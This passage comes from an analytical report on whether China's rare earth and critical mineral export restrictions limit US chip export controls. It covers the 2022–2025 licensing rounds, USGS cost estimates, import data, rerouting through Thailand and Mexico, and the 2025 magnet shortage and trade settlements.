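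But China can retaliate in a different industry. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs, and China responded by restricting magnet exports, which hurt carmakers. Miller worried that this would happen again, with Washington threatening Chinese chip buyers and Beijing threatening factories across the American economy. Escalation dominance depends on the whole dispute, so an advantage in chips is not enough to establish it.

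McGuire replied that his licence would also hurt Chinese carmakers. He added that the American advantage extends across technology, and that Tencent and Alibaba, China's two most valuable companies, still depend on American products. Miller accepted that the United States needed some way to inflict comparable pain, but he was unsure that anyone would believe a threat that included the smartphone supply chain. He wondered whether a financial, political or military threat would work better.

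The two men's underlying disagreement was about which government would give in first, and neither had much evidence. Miller's best evidence was that the White House reacted at once when a magnet shortage threatened the car industry in April and May 2025. For China, he offered what he called his "mental model", in which the political system lets leaders ignore short-run falls in living standards. Jordan Schneider, the host, added President Xi's harsh youth and the Covid restrictions that China kept long after other countries had dropped theirs. The Covid example also counts against this view, since Beijing abandoned most of those restrictions in December 2022, within about two weeks of street protests.

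Schneider also pointed out that the White House had tolerated considerable economic harm from its own tariffs. Miller replied that the cost of the tariffs was spread so thinly that it barely showed in national statistics, while a threat to car production brought an immediate political reaction. If he is right, a government can bear a large loss spread over everyone more easily than a smaller one that closes a few well-known factories. That could be true of China as well, and a shortage at BYD would be a concentrated loss of this kind.

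Drawing on his time in government, McGuire says Biden officials privately warned Beijing that they could escalate too, and he believes this deterred larger rare earth restrictions. But he also told ChinaTalk that the October 2022 controls surprised Chinese officials, who needed time to work out how to respond. Either the warnings or the surprise could explain China's restraint in those years.

Two earlier cut-offs are probably better evidence than anything in the exchange. In April 2018 the United States banned sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which halted its main operations within weeks. Xi appealed to Trump, and ZTE got its supplies back after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its board. When Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, its phone business nearly collapsed, but Beijing made no comparable deal and Huawei eventually rebuilt the business around Chinese chips.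 So a severe cut-off has worked once, against ZTE, before China had the laws and licensing system to retaliate.

### Keeping security rules out of the bargain

McGuire also warned that Washington should never retaliate with a control that it needs anyway for national security. Suppose BIS already plans to restrict another class of chipmaking tools because they would help China make AI chips. If it announces the restriction as a response to rare earth controls, Beijing can offer to lift those controls if BIS drops the restriction. BIS would then have to withdraw it, and if it tried again a year later, Chinese officials would say that Washington had broken the deal. A licence requirement for phone and car chips suits McGuire's purpose because he would be happy to give it up.

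CSIS wants export controls kept out of bargaining altogether, while McGuire would allow bargaining with controls created for that purpose. Both worry about security controls being used as negotiating tools. At a House hearing in November 2025, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, argued that Trump had done this with export controls, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

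McGuire would negotiate only over controls invented for bargaining, which are easy to trade away but hard to take seriously because everyone knows that Washington does not want to enforce them. Controls that Washington does want are more believable, but he would not negotiate over those.

Beijing can also ignore the distinction. McGuire described the Affiliates Rule as routine maintenance to stop companies from evading the Entity List through unlisted subsidiaries, but China still got the rule suspended at Busan. Washington has since made the distinction even less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November 2026 rule as a security measure, but credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The Treasury Secretary led the 2025 trade talks with China, so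 Chinese negotiators could reasonably treat the rule as something to bargain over.

### Camba's five comparisons

McGuire wants the United States to threaten sharp, immediate harm because he thinks it would "clearly lose" a contest of long-term pain. Camba (2026), a researcher affiliated with the Atlantic Council, expects almost the opposite. In *The Burn and the Choke*, he compares how long each country's leverage would have lasted if both had pushed their 2025 controls to the limit, and finds that the United States had the advantage on all five dimensions he considers.

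| Dimension | China's rare earths | America's chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Pressure is greatest at the start, then high prices and public money bring new supply | Chinese companies lose the chance to learn from the newest chips and tools |
| Replaceability | Ore is widespread and the refining methods are decades old, but heavy rare earths take longer | American and allied companies control about 90% of chipmaking equipment |
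| Precision | A ban also raises prices for China's own magnet makers | Performance thresholds single out particular chips |
| Feedback | Each cut-off strengthens American support for other suppliers | Chinese purchases help pay for the next generation of American chips |
| Sustainability | Pollution and rising costs make refining harder to keep up | American technology companies and investors can fund the lead for years |

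Camba's argument is strongest on how long China's leverage would last. After China cut off rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and the Japanese government paid to develop other suppliers. Camba adds that Europe replaced most of its Russian energy imports in less than two years after the invasion of Ukraine. The European comparison is less helpful, because many countries already sold oil and gas, while almost no one outside China refines the rare earth dysprosium.

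He is least convincing when he argues that China cannot aim its controls precisely. As evidence, he cites a jump of about 40% in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025, after a disruption to shipments. In his account, traders hoard material when they expect controls, which raises prices for Chinese manufacturers too. That may happen for a while, but an export restriction should eventually leave more material in China. China's commerce ministry also approves licences buyer by buyer, whereas a chip performance threshold cannot distinguish between buyers.

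Camba and McGuire disagree about whether the United States gains from its decision to sell H200s to China. Camba says it does, because the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, sees no upside. He says the sales could give China about as much computing power as it makes for itself in a year, depending on the size of the orders. If McGuire is right, the sales weaken the export controls, and Camba is wrong to count them as a strength.

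Even if Camba is right on all five counts, he has shown only who would win a long contest. Much of his evidence concerns changes that take years, such as the new refineries, which he expects to make a large difference by the early 2030s if they open as planned. A President facing closed car plants would have only weeks to respond. If American carmakers held six weeks of magnets and Chinese carmakers held sixteen weeks of advanced chips, the American plants would close ten weeks earlier, regardless of which country would have the advantage in 2032. If the two stocks were reversed, Beijing would face the first crisis.

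Camba mentions in passing the figures most relevant to those early weeks. American defence stockpiles can keep some weapons production going for several months, and the Korean carmakers Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of magnets and rare earths for their electric and hybrid cars. Carmakers can evidently afford a large stock if they want one. Camba also grants that China won the pause in the Affiliates Rule through its threats. The pause came 31 days after the rule was published.

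The erosion of China's leverage could even make the near future more dangerous. If Chinese officials agree with Camba that it will be much weaker by the early 2030s, they have a reason to use it before then.

### Substitutes for chips

If a cut-off encourages buyers to find other suppliers, American chip controls should encourage China to make its own chips. Schneider teased people who warn that chip controls only speed up Chinese chipmaking, predicting that they would forget to apply the same logic to rare earths. Supporters of chip controls can make the opposite mistake, applying that logic to rare earths but not to chips.

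Miller asked whether it is easier to copy a rare earth refinery or an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Refining rare earths relies on old chemistry, whereas only ASML makes the lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. According to McGuire, each machine produces its light by firing a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin. A machine has more than 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to ship. ASML's chief executive has said that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the technology.

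China has started to find substitutes. Its toolmakers more than doubled their share of the home market between 2020 and 2023, though only to 14%. A factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. McGuire estimated that Huawei's AI chips would supply about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, even on the most generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. He also expected Nvidia's lead in quality to grow from five times to seventeen times within two years. McGuire helped design the controls and may be inclined to favour them, but he bases the quality forecast on Huawei's own plans.

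Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, had just visited Huawei and found that it was again selling phones people wanted. The phones' chips are worse than those Huawei used to buy from TSMC, so it makes up some of the difference by improving customers' photographs in remote data centres. McGuire agreed that "good enough" is easier to reach in a phone. Phone chips are smaller than AI chips, so a lower share of them fail in manufacturing. He has estimated that China makes more than 50 million advanced phone chips a year.

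This creates a problem for his own proposal. A licence requirement for all chips of 14 nanometres or below would mainly affect phones, computers and cars, where China can replace foreign chips sooner than it can in AI. If BIS enforced the requirement, or merely kept it as a threat, Xiaomi and BYD would have good reason to move their orders to Chinese factories. Washington might therefore be able to use the threat only once or twice. The controls on AI chips and the machines that make them should remain effective for longer, because substitutes are much harder to build.

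Coercion therefore leads to substitutes in both countries, at speeds that depend on the product. Camba expects light rare earths such as lanthanum to become available from other suppliers fairly quickly, but dysprosium and terbium slowly. A fair comparison would be between the materials where China's position is strongest and the products where America's is. The American lead still looks more durable on that comparison, but by a smaller margin than if AI chips are compared with rare earths in general.

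### Why Beijing holds back

Chinese officials can see the same danger. Xing and Hu argue that overusing rare earth controls would push the United States to invest at home and work more closely with suppliers such as Australia and Japan. They call the conflict between short-term gains and long-term erosion the "central paradox" of China's strategy. Beijing therefore tightens licensing when it wants to apply pressure and loosens it once talks make progress.

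Xing and Hu find this pattern in the export figures for 2025. China's rare earth exports were 4.8% higher in April than a year earlier, then 5.7% lower in May. In June, after talks with the United States in London, they were 60.3% higher, and growth stayed above 20% in July and August. Xing and Hu accept that Beijing did not plan every change, because exporters were also learning a new licensing procedure. The totals also combine all customers and many products, so they do not show how MOFCOM treated American magnet buyers.

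China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports only eight days after the US Bureau of Industry and Security filed the remote access rule, as one would expect if China were saving its leverage for a rule it minds more.

Holding back on new chip controls can also stop the erosion of China's leverage. Camba says that cheap and reliable Chinese imports long discouraged other countries from building refineries, and easier Chinese export licensing would bring those imports back. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) finds that the American government failed to develop a sufficient response in the 15 years after the 2010 cut-off, while China deepened the world's dependence on its refineries. By 2025, the need to avoid further escalation limited what Washington could do. Japan got a lasting benefit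 from the 2010 shock because its government kept funding other suppliers after the crisis passed.

Miller thinks the threat of Chinese restrictions may now be enough to make companies build refineries. If China keeps the October 2025 rules in reserve, he argues, it will lose its leverage without having used it. The years after China's 2010 cut-off give reason to doubt this, but that cut-off was brief and aimed at Japan, whereas the 2025 restrictions stopped production at an American car plant.

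China may also find new materials to restrict as its existing restrictions become less effective. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected each round of Chinese controls to be more damaging and harder to offset than the last. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) names ytterbium-171, an isotope with uses in quantum computing, as a possible future chokepoint. Much like McGuire, it recommends that the United States build up its own leverage as well as its supply, since China's dominance of rare earths is likely to last.

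### How much new supply is enough

McGuire argues that the United States can escape most of the danger long before it fully replaces Chinese supplies, because the first new supplies would go to the most important users. Even if full independence from China required half the world's supply of some mineral, he says, 20% or 30% would cover weapons makers and critical infrastructure. He thinks a serious effort could bring substantial production online in one to two years, for less than the government spent under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories.

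Treasury Secretary Bessent was just as optimistic the day after the Busan truce. He forecast new supplies within two years and said that the United States already had "offsetting measures" that would keep China from using its leverage again, according to the Washington Examiner. But Bessent had an interest in defending the truce, and earlier that month he had drawn a more cautious lesson from China's new rules. He said then that the United States had to become self-sufficient, either alone or with its allies, according to The Signal's *Bessent* (2025).

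How soon Washington acts depends on how quickly new supply lowers the cost of retaliation. In the illustrative starting case above, that cost has to fall from 40 to below 25 before Washington acts. This takes three years if the cost falls by a fifth each year, and five years if it falls by a tenth.

McGuire's order of priority would also leave carmakers waiting if the first new tonnes went to missiles and the power grid, and it was the car industry's troubles that alarmed the White House in 2025. The United States could therefore secure its weapons production years before it removed the political pressure that makes retaliation effective. The war with Iran has added to the military demand that would be met first. In May 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans*, Mallaby pointed out that American forces had used up large numbers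 of missiles and interceptors and would need rare earths to replace them. He also thought the chip controls were working somewhat better by then, and judged that neither country had the upper hand.

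## Whether mineral restrictions slowed US chip controls from 2022 to 2024

The Biden administration issued three large packages of chip controls between October 2022 and December 2024. Over the same period, China began requiring licenses to export gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and then banned sales of all but graphite to the United States. The three packages support the view that retaliation does not limit US controls, but the administration might have issued more packages, or stricter ones, without the threat to minerals.

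### How to recognise deterrence

If BIS drafts a control and then drops it, nothing appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and officials have little reason to explain the decision. A rule that arrives late or full of loopholes does not prove that officials feared Chinese retaliation, either. McGuire told ChinaTalk that some loopholes survived because American companies lobbied for them, some because allies would not agree to everything Washington wanted, and others appeared because the technology changed while officials were writing the rules. He did not list Chinese minerals as a cause, though a former official might be reluctant to say that China had deterred the government.

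Chinese restraint is just as hard to interpret. Beijing may have held back in 2022 because it lacked the means to retaliate, because it was saving its strongest restrictions for a bigger dispute, or because American officials had privately offered it something. Magnet shipments to the United States would have continued in all three cases, so they don't show which explanation is right. If China lacked the means in 2022, it may have gained them by 2025, whereas if it was waiting for a bigger dispute, it already had them. If there was a private bargain, Washington had accepted a limit on its chip controls before China restricted any supplies.

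The strongest evidence that mineral restrictions limit US chip controls would be a rule that Washington withdrew, postponed or narrowed soon after a Chinese restriction, especially if the officials responsible named minerals as the reason. A wider rule issued by BIS in response to a restriction, despite expecting further retaliation, would be evidence against a limit. That evidence would be stronger the more harm officials expected. If they expected very little, their decision would not show what they would do when car plants were about to close.

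### No mineral response in 2022

China did not restrict any minerals in response to the October 2022 controls. Instead, it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December and was preparing about $143 billion of support for its own chip industry, according to Moors and DiMolfetta (2022). They also asked American analysts whether China would restrict rare earths next. They had reason to ask, because in October Yu Miaojie, a member of a MOFCOM advisory committee, had said that China could restrict rare earth exports or raise tariffs on them.

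Analysts did not expect China to retaliate by cutting off mineral supplies. Chris Miller said that most forms of retaliation would disrupt supply chains China belonged to and shrink its role in the world economy. A cut-off would also push the United States to buy from Australia or mine more at home. Jeff McElroy, a country-risk analyst, called the use of rare earths against the United States "extremely unlikely". The Commerce Department declined to speculate about Chinese reactions, described its controls as "surgical", and added more than 30 Chinese organisations to its blacklist that month.

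The forecast was right for more than two years, then proved wrong in April 2025. One argument for it, that China would not want to lose the revenue, was weak because American imports of rare earth compounds and metals were worth only $160 million in 2021. The argument about driving customers away was better, but the analysts mistook a reason for Beijing to wait for a reason never to use rare earths as leverage. McGuire thinks Beijing stopped waiting because the tariffs of April 2025 reached far beyond technology.

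The private American warnings that McGuire describes may also have encouraged Beijing to wait. Along with threatening to escalate, Washington told Beijing that the chip controls served their announced purpose, that more would follow along the same lines, and that talks on other subjects could continue.

This is one participant's account. Besides the surprise, McGuire recalls that Beijing's attitude at the time was that it would build its own chips and compete. A government that expects to solve the problem itself has less reason to retaliate, whether or not it has been warned. Schneider, who interviewed him, suspected that China's leaders had not grasped how much damage the controls would do, because the people briefing them were afraid to say so.

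The message also offered Beijing some reassurance that Washington meant to stay on a known course. If US officials later felt bound by that, China had obtained a limit of sorts on US controls without withholding any supplies. But McGuire does not describe any promise to stop, and the next two packages of controls both went further than the first.

### From licences to a ban

| American measure | Chinese mineral measure | Delay | Washington's next major step |
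|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and equipment controls, 7 October 2022 | Gallium and germanium licences, 3 July 2023 | 269 days | Wider controls, 106 days later |
| Wider controls, 17 October 2023 | Graphite licences, 20 October 2023 | 3 days | New equipment and memory controls, 409 days later |
| No single trigger | Antimony licences, in force 15 September 2024 | None to measure | The same controls, 78 days later |
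| Equipment and memory controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, 3 December 2024 | 1 day | AI Diffusion Rule and chip factory checks, about six weeks later |

The first delay is long only if China was responding to the United States. The Netherlands had moved to restrict chipmaking equipment on 30 June 2023, three days before China announced the gallium and germanium licences, and Japan had done so in March. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* treats the licences as retaliation against all three countries, while MOFCOM said they were not aimed at any particular country. Combs's finding that Chinese retaliation sped up therefore depends partly on which country's action the delay is measured from. The graphite licences could also have been a response to either the United States or the European Union, which had opened an investigation into Chinese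 electric cars on 4 October 2023. Those cars' batteries contain graphite.

The United States tightened its chip controls after China imposed export licences on gallium and germanium. In October 2023 BIS stopped Nvidia from selling China the H800, a chip that fell just outside the 2022 rules. McGuire calls the year it took to close that gap a failure, but nearly nine months of it had passed before China restricted any mineral, so gallium can't explain most of the delay.

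Fourteen months then passed before the next major package. This gap offers the strongest case for deterrence, because it is the longest and follows both sets of Chinese licensing requirements. But it is only 37 days longer than the previous gap, and lobbying and negotiations with allies would produce the same pattern.

The antimony licences are a better test because China moved first. MOFCOM announced them in August 2024, and Combs reads them as a warning at a time of rising tension rather than a response to any single American measure. If Beijing meant to discourage the next package of US controls, it failed, because on 2 December BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and 24 kinds of chipmaking tools, and added 140 Chinese firms to the Entity List. The warning might still have led officials to remove something from the package before they published it.

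The next day, MOFCOM responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* notes that this was China's first mineral restriction aimed at the United States alone. The notice, translated by Georgetown University's CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), also made people in any country legally liable if they passed the Chinese materials on to American buyers. Combs thinks officials had probably prepared the notice in advance, which would explain the speed. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China already controlled exports of these materials.

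The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule and new checks for chip factories in January 2025. This is weak evidence of resolve, because the administration was days from leaving office and its successor would have to face China's response. MOFCOM evidently recognised this too. On 16 January it publicly signalled that it was ready to restrict more minerals, which Combs interprets as a warning to Donald Trump.

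### What the government expected a ban to cost

Two weeks before the ban, the US Geological Survey published an estimate of what would happen if China stopped all exports of gallium and germanium, to every country, for a year.

The researchers began with the market outside China. From past prices, they estimated gallium's price elasticity of demand at −0.53, which means that when the price doubles, buyers purchase about 69% as much as before (2^−0.53). After accounting for stocks and spare capacity elsewhere, they calculated that gallium would rise to about 2.6 times its old price and that buyers outside China would then purchase roughly 60% of the old amount (2.6^−0.53). They assumed that American buyers would lose the same share as everyone else.

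The next step was to work out what a 40% shortage would do to the rest of the economy. The researchers used government tables of what each of 405 American industries buys from the others. A computer searched for the pattern of output closest to the one before the cut-off that needed no more gallium than was left. In USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), these are the results:

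| Material cut off | Change in price | Change in supply outside China | Loss of US GDP | Low to high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | About +158% | −39.5% | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | +26% | −5.5% | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | | | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The gallium loss equals about 0.013% of American GDP, and nearly half of it would fall on the semiconductor industry. Only 6% of the total loss comes from the higher price of gallium. The rest is the value of products that companies could not make, which is large because a chip sells for far more than the gallium inside it. The germanium loss is smaller, mainly because other countries had more stocks and capacity. Inventories alone could have replaced 58% of China's germanium exports.

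The researchers assumed customers could not switch to products made without the metals, which overstates the loss. They also counted only metals, compounds and wafers, which understates it by leaving out any shortage of foreign-made devices that contain gallium. The estimate differs most from what followed because China's actual ban covered only the United States. Germany, Japan and Canada could still buy Chinese gallium with a licence, and American companies could buy from them.

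### What the ban did cost

The Geological Survey's annual figures come from *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), *Germanium* (Tolcin) and *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026). The figures for 2025, when the ban was in force until November, are estimates.

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports (kg, gross) | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
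| Gallium consumption (kg) | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Gallium import price ($ per kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Germanium metal imports (kg) | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| Germanium dioxide imports (kg) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Germanium metal price ($ per kg, Europe) | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |
| Antimony oxide imports (tonnes) | 17,000 | 14,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
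| Antimony price ($ per lb) | 6.18 | 5.49 | 10.24 | 25.00 |

American companies imported more than twice as much gallium metal in the year of the ban as in the year before, and used slightly more gallium. They paid $141 more per kilogram, or about $3.5 million more for 25,000 kilograms. Wafer imports fell, most steeply in 2023, but China had supplied under 5% of them before the licences, according to *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution. American manufacturers made more wafers themselves. Some buyers also seem to have anticipated the ban, since China's share of wafer imports jumped to 79% in November 2024.

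The licences raised gallium prices inside China as well. Dair (2025), in *Gallium*, puts the Chinese price at $240 a kilogram in June 2023 and $420 in October 2024, a rise of 75%. Chinese exports had nevertheless recovered by then as MOFCOM granted licences. The price rise gives some support to Camba's claim that China's controls also hurt its own manufacturers. By May 2025, however, the Chinese price had fallen because producers could not sell their surplus abroad and solar panel makers needed less, while the price in Rotterdam had reached $687.

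Germanium is the best evidence that the ban did real harm. The Geological Survey's researchers had expected the price to rise 26% even if China stopped exports to every country, but the average price more than doubled. Imports of the metal, which is used in infrared lenses, fell by two-thirds. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, probably because buyers hurried to get Canadian material before new tariffs, but total germanium imports still fell by a quarter. The Takshashila Institution argues that American consumption held up anyway because of recycling and stocks that companies had built up in 2023 and 2024. That is plausible, but nobody publishes the germanium consumption figures needed to confirm it.

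China's antimony restrictions hurt the United States almost entirely by raising the price, which went up by nearly $15 a pound. Imports rose, although some of the antimony probably went into storage. At the 2024 US consumption of 28,600 tonnes, the price increase would cost buyers about $930 million a year, far more than the increase for gallium. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every buyer paid the market price and doesn't subtract the gains to American recyclers, who supply some of the antimony.

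### Through Thailand and Mexico

Some of the banned material reached American buyers through other countries. Thailand and Mexico mine hardly any antimony and have one smelter each, but between December 2024 and April 2025 they sent the United States 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides, more than in nearly the previous three years combined, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation. A Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped about 27 times as much antimony to the United States as it had a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company that used to import from the Chinese parent.

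The shipping records do not always show where the raw material came from. But Thailand and Mexico had also become top-three markets for Chinese antimony, so it probably came from China. If oxide imports arrived evenly through 2025, the two countries supplied at most a quarter of them during those five months, so American buyers must have found most of their supply elsewhere.

Gallium is easier to hide. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, told Reuters he was getting about 200 kilograms a month out of China. Buying agents collected it from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. That would be 2.4 tonnes a year, about an eighth of the gallium the United States reports using. He wanted 500 kilograms a month but thought larger shipments would attract attention. He was not breaking American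 law, because the United States does not forbid its companies to buy these minerals from China.

After China began requiring export licences for germanium in 2023, the metal reached the United States indirectly. China has reported no direct exports of germanium metal to the United States since August of that year, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Tracking China's Ban on Germanium Metal Exports*. Yet American imports were higher in 2023 and 2024 than before, with Germany and Belgium supplying a larger share. The licence requirement was already close to a ban on direct sales, so the formal ban of December 2024 mattered mostly because it threatened the middlemen.

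China then made rerouting harder. In May 2025 MOFCOM accused foreign buyers of colluding with "domestic lawbreakers", and more than ten ministries joined a campaign against smuggling, for which serious offenders can spend over five years in prison. *China Still Keeps Antimony, Germanium Exports to a Strategic Trickle* reported that antimony exports to Thailand had fallen by 90% by July. China had also cut germanium sales to all buyers, exporting 7,520 kilograms in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 36,656 in the same months of 2023. China does not need to catch many smugglers when it exports so little, but it loses customers in Germany and Japan with whom it had no dispute.

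### Whether the harm was larger than it looked

CSIS thinks American officials were too relaxed about China's mineral restrictions. In late 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that "there are other sources of . . . gallium in the world". CSIS objects that refiners in Japan and elsewhere still refine mostly Chinese metal, and that a refiner who sells to an American customer risks losing that supply. Korean companies waited months for export licences, some of which China's Ministry of Commerce refused. The German adhesives maker Henkel had to suspend deliveries when it ran short of antimony.

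CSIS also estimates that the United States uses up to 200 tonnes of gallium a year, counting the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs. That is ten times the official figure, so the steady consumption in the table covers only a small part of American exposure. CSIS weakens its case a little by citing a Geological Survey estimate that a gallium embargo would cause an $8 billion loss, which is the top of the range. The central estimate is $3.1 billion.

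Combs agrees that the exposure is mostly indirect and thinks this explains why the United States had so few disruptions from the early restrictions. The country makes few of the products that use these minerals and imports the finished goods instead. American buyers would have faced sudden shortages if China had cut off the Asian factories that supply them, but the December 2024 ban still let those factories apply for licences.

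Deterrence depends on the cost officials expected when they signed the rule, and they seem to have expected a small one. On 19 November, USGS (2024) announced its estimate that a gallium and germanium ban would cost $3.4 billion, and BIS issued the new controls 13 days later. The decision suggests that the White House thought the controls were worth more than the ban would cost, so even certain retaliation would not have stopped it. If so, the prospect of Chinese retaliation is not always enough to stop a chip control.

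The decision to impose the December controls is much weaker evidence about magnets. The $600 billion loss that Fishman cites for neodymium is over 170 times the estimate for gallium and germanium. If the White House had valued the controls at $20 billion, it would have gone ahead even knowing that a gallium ban would follow. Under a threat to neodymium, it would have gone ahead only if officials put the chance of a cut-off below about 3%. Even if the neodymium figure were ten times too high, that threshold would be only 33%.

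Between 2022 and 2024, the United States did not have to choose between imposing chip controls and buying Chinese rare earth magnets, because China kept selling them. Beijing's only new rare earth restriction in those years was a December 2023 ban on exporting processing equipment, which made it harder for other countries to start refining rare earths themselves.

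## Whether rare earth restrictions forced Washington back in 2025

China began requiring export licences for rare earth magnets in April 2025, during a dispute that started over tariffs. By the end of October, each government had imposed several new controls and then lifted or suspended most of them, and Washington had suspended its Affiliates Rule. That suspension is the most direct evidence that China's control over mineral supplies can limit American export controls. The strength of this evidence depends on what each side gave up and on whether President Trump would have made the same deal without a threat to mineral supplies.

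### The magnet shortage

Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April. Two days later MOFCOM began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The order, which appears in full in CIRS Group's *China Imposes Export Controls on Certain Medium-to-Heavy Rare-Earth-Related Items*, took effect at once. It covered metals, alloys and oxides, as well as samarium-cobalt magnets and neodymium magnets with terbium or dysprosium added.

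Plain neodymium magnets needed no licence but could still be held at customs. Officers could ask an exporter to prove that a shipment was off the list, and they held the goods until they had an answer, according to the metals data company SMM (2025). Exporters of listed magnets had to apply for a new licence for each shipment and could wait up to 45 working days, CNN's Gan reported in *China isn’t getting rid of its controls over rare earths*.

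China's magnet exports halved in April. In May they fell by more than half again, to 1,238 tonnes, 74% less than a year earlier and the lowest monthly total since February 2020, according to GDN Online. American buyers lost an even larger share. Bloomberg's *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025) reports that they received 46 tonnes in May. The figure for July 2024 was about 590 tonnes, so if that was a typical month, the United States was getting about 8% of its usual supply.

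The best-known stoppage was at Ford's Explorer plant in Chicago, which stood idle for a week in May. Fortune (2025) attributed this to a shortage of rare earths, but according to Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant*, Ford had brought forward a week of downtime it had already planned, so it may have lost little production that month. June was worse for Ford, whose chief executive, Jim Farley, called its supply "hand-to-mouth" and later said it had shut factories over the previous three weeks, without saying which. The European parts makers' association, CLEPA, reported in *Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths disrupt European* (2025) that several production lines and plants had closed across Europe by 4 June.

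The carmakers' warnings reached Washington before most of these stoppages. On 9 May, 35 days after China introduced the licences, trade groups for carmakers and their suppliers wrote to Trump officials. The groups expected the shortage to disrupt American assembly lines by the end of the month, according to E&E News' *Why Trump’s trade fight with China is roiling EV markets*. Shepardson and Martina (2025) reported in *Car makers warn China’s rare earth curbs could halt production* that the head of the carmakers' group later said American negotiators had raised the problem in Geneva that month.

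The mass factory closures that the industry feared never happened, so the White House was responding to the forecast of closures at least as much as to lost production. This strengthens the case that China can deter new controls, because it suggests that Beijing doesn't have to close many factories before American officials want a settlement.

### Geneva and the Huawei guidance

On 12 May the two governments announced they would cut most of their new tariffs. They agreed to a 90-day suspension from 14 May and kept a 10% tariff on each side, according to the law firm White & Case. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the promise covered the rare earth licences.

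Beijing read the promise more narrowly. It took 28 American companies off its export control list, which let Chinese suppliers apply for licences to sell to them, but it kept the licensing system. On the day of the announcement, an account linked to state television posted that the rare earth controls were continuing. Gan found experts who thought Beijing meant to keep requiring licences for a long time so that it could withhold them if the United States raised tariffs again.

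The next day, BIS published guidance on Chinese AI chips. According to Akin Gump's memo *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the guidance applies General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item if you know that someone broke the export rules in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made with American technology and without the required licence, so a company that used them could be breaking American law. Its first press release said that this applied anywhere in the world. By 16 May BIS had replaced that release with a milder one that warned of risks, but the guidance remained in place.

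BIS also announced on 13 May that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide chip licensing requirements. This was a large change, but it mainly helped buyers outside China and left the existing restrictions on Chinese buyers in place.

CSIS links the Huawei guidance to China's decision to stop exporting rare earths altogether in mid-May. The timing fits, and when Trump accused China on 30 May of breaking the Geneva agreement, the Chinese embassy replied by complaining about American semiconductor controls. But the guidance came after the tariffs and can't have started the shortage, because magnet exports had already halved in April. Nor did magnet shipments stop completely, since some Chinese producers were getting their first licences in May, including for sales to Volkswagen. Still, the guidance may well have made Beijing slower to approve American orders.

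### American countermeasures and the June settlement

An official told Shepardson and Martina that the Geneva agreement did not cover American export controls, and warned that Washington might retaliate with such controls if China's slow licensing forced carmakers to stop production. Washington had already begun to do so. BIS restricted chip-design software and ethane through "is informed" letters, which tell individual companies that they need a licence for a particular product. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.

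These letters gave the United States something to trade within weeks, as McGuire would later recommend, but they also stopped American exporters from selling to some of their customers. They make the June settlement harder to interpret because, by the time negotiators met in London, each side was withholding goods the other wanted, so the magnets were not the only source of pressure.

According to CSIS, China agreed to issue rare earth licences. In return, the United States agreed to lift its new controls and allow licensed exports of Nvidia's H20, and at least implied that it would not issue new export controls on China. Treasury Secretary Bessent said China had agreed to ship magnets faster to companies that had regularly received them before.

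Chinese exports of rare earth magnets to the United States recovered quickly. They rose to 353 tonnes in June, more than seven times the May figure (Lv and Howe, *China's exports of rare earth magnets to the US surge in June*, 2025). In July they reached 619 tonnes, 4.8% more than a year earlier (S&P Global, *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July*, 2025).

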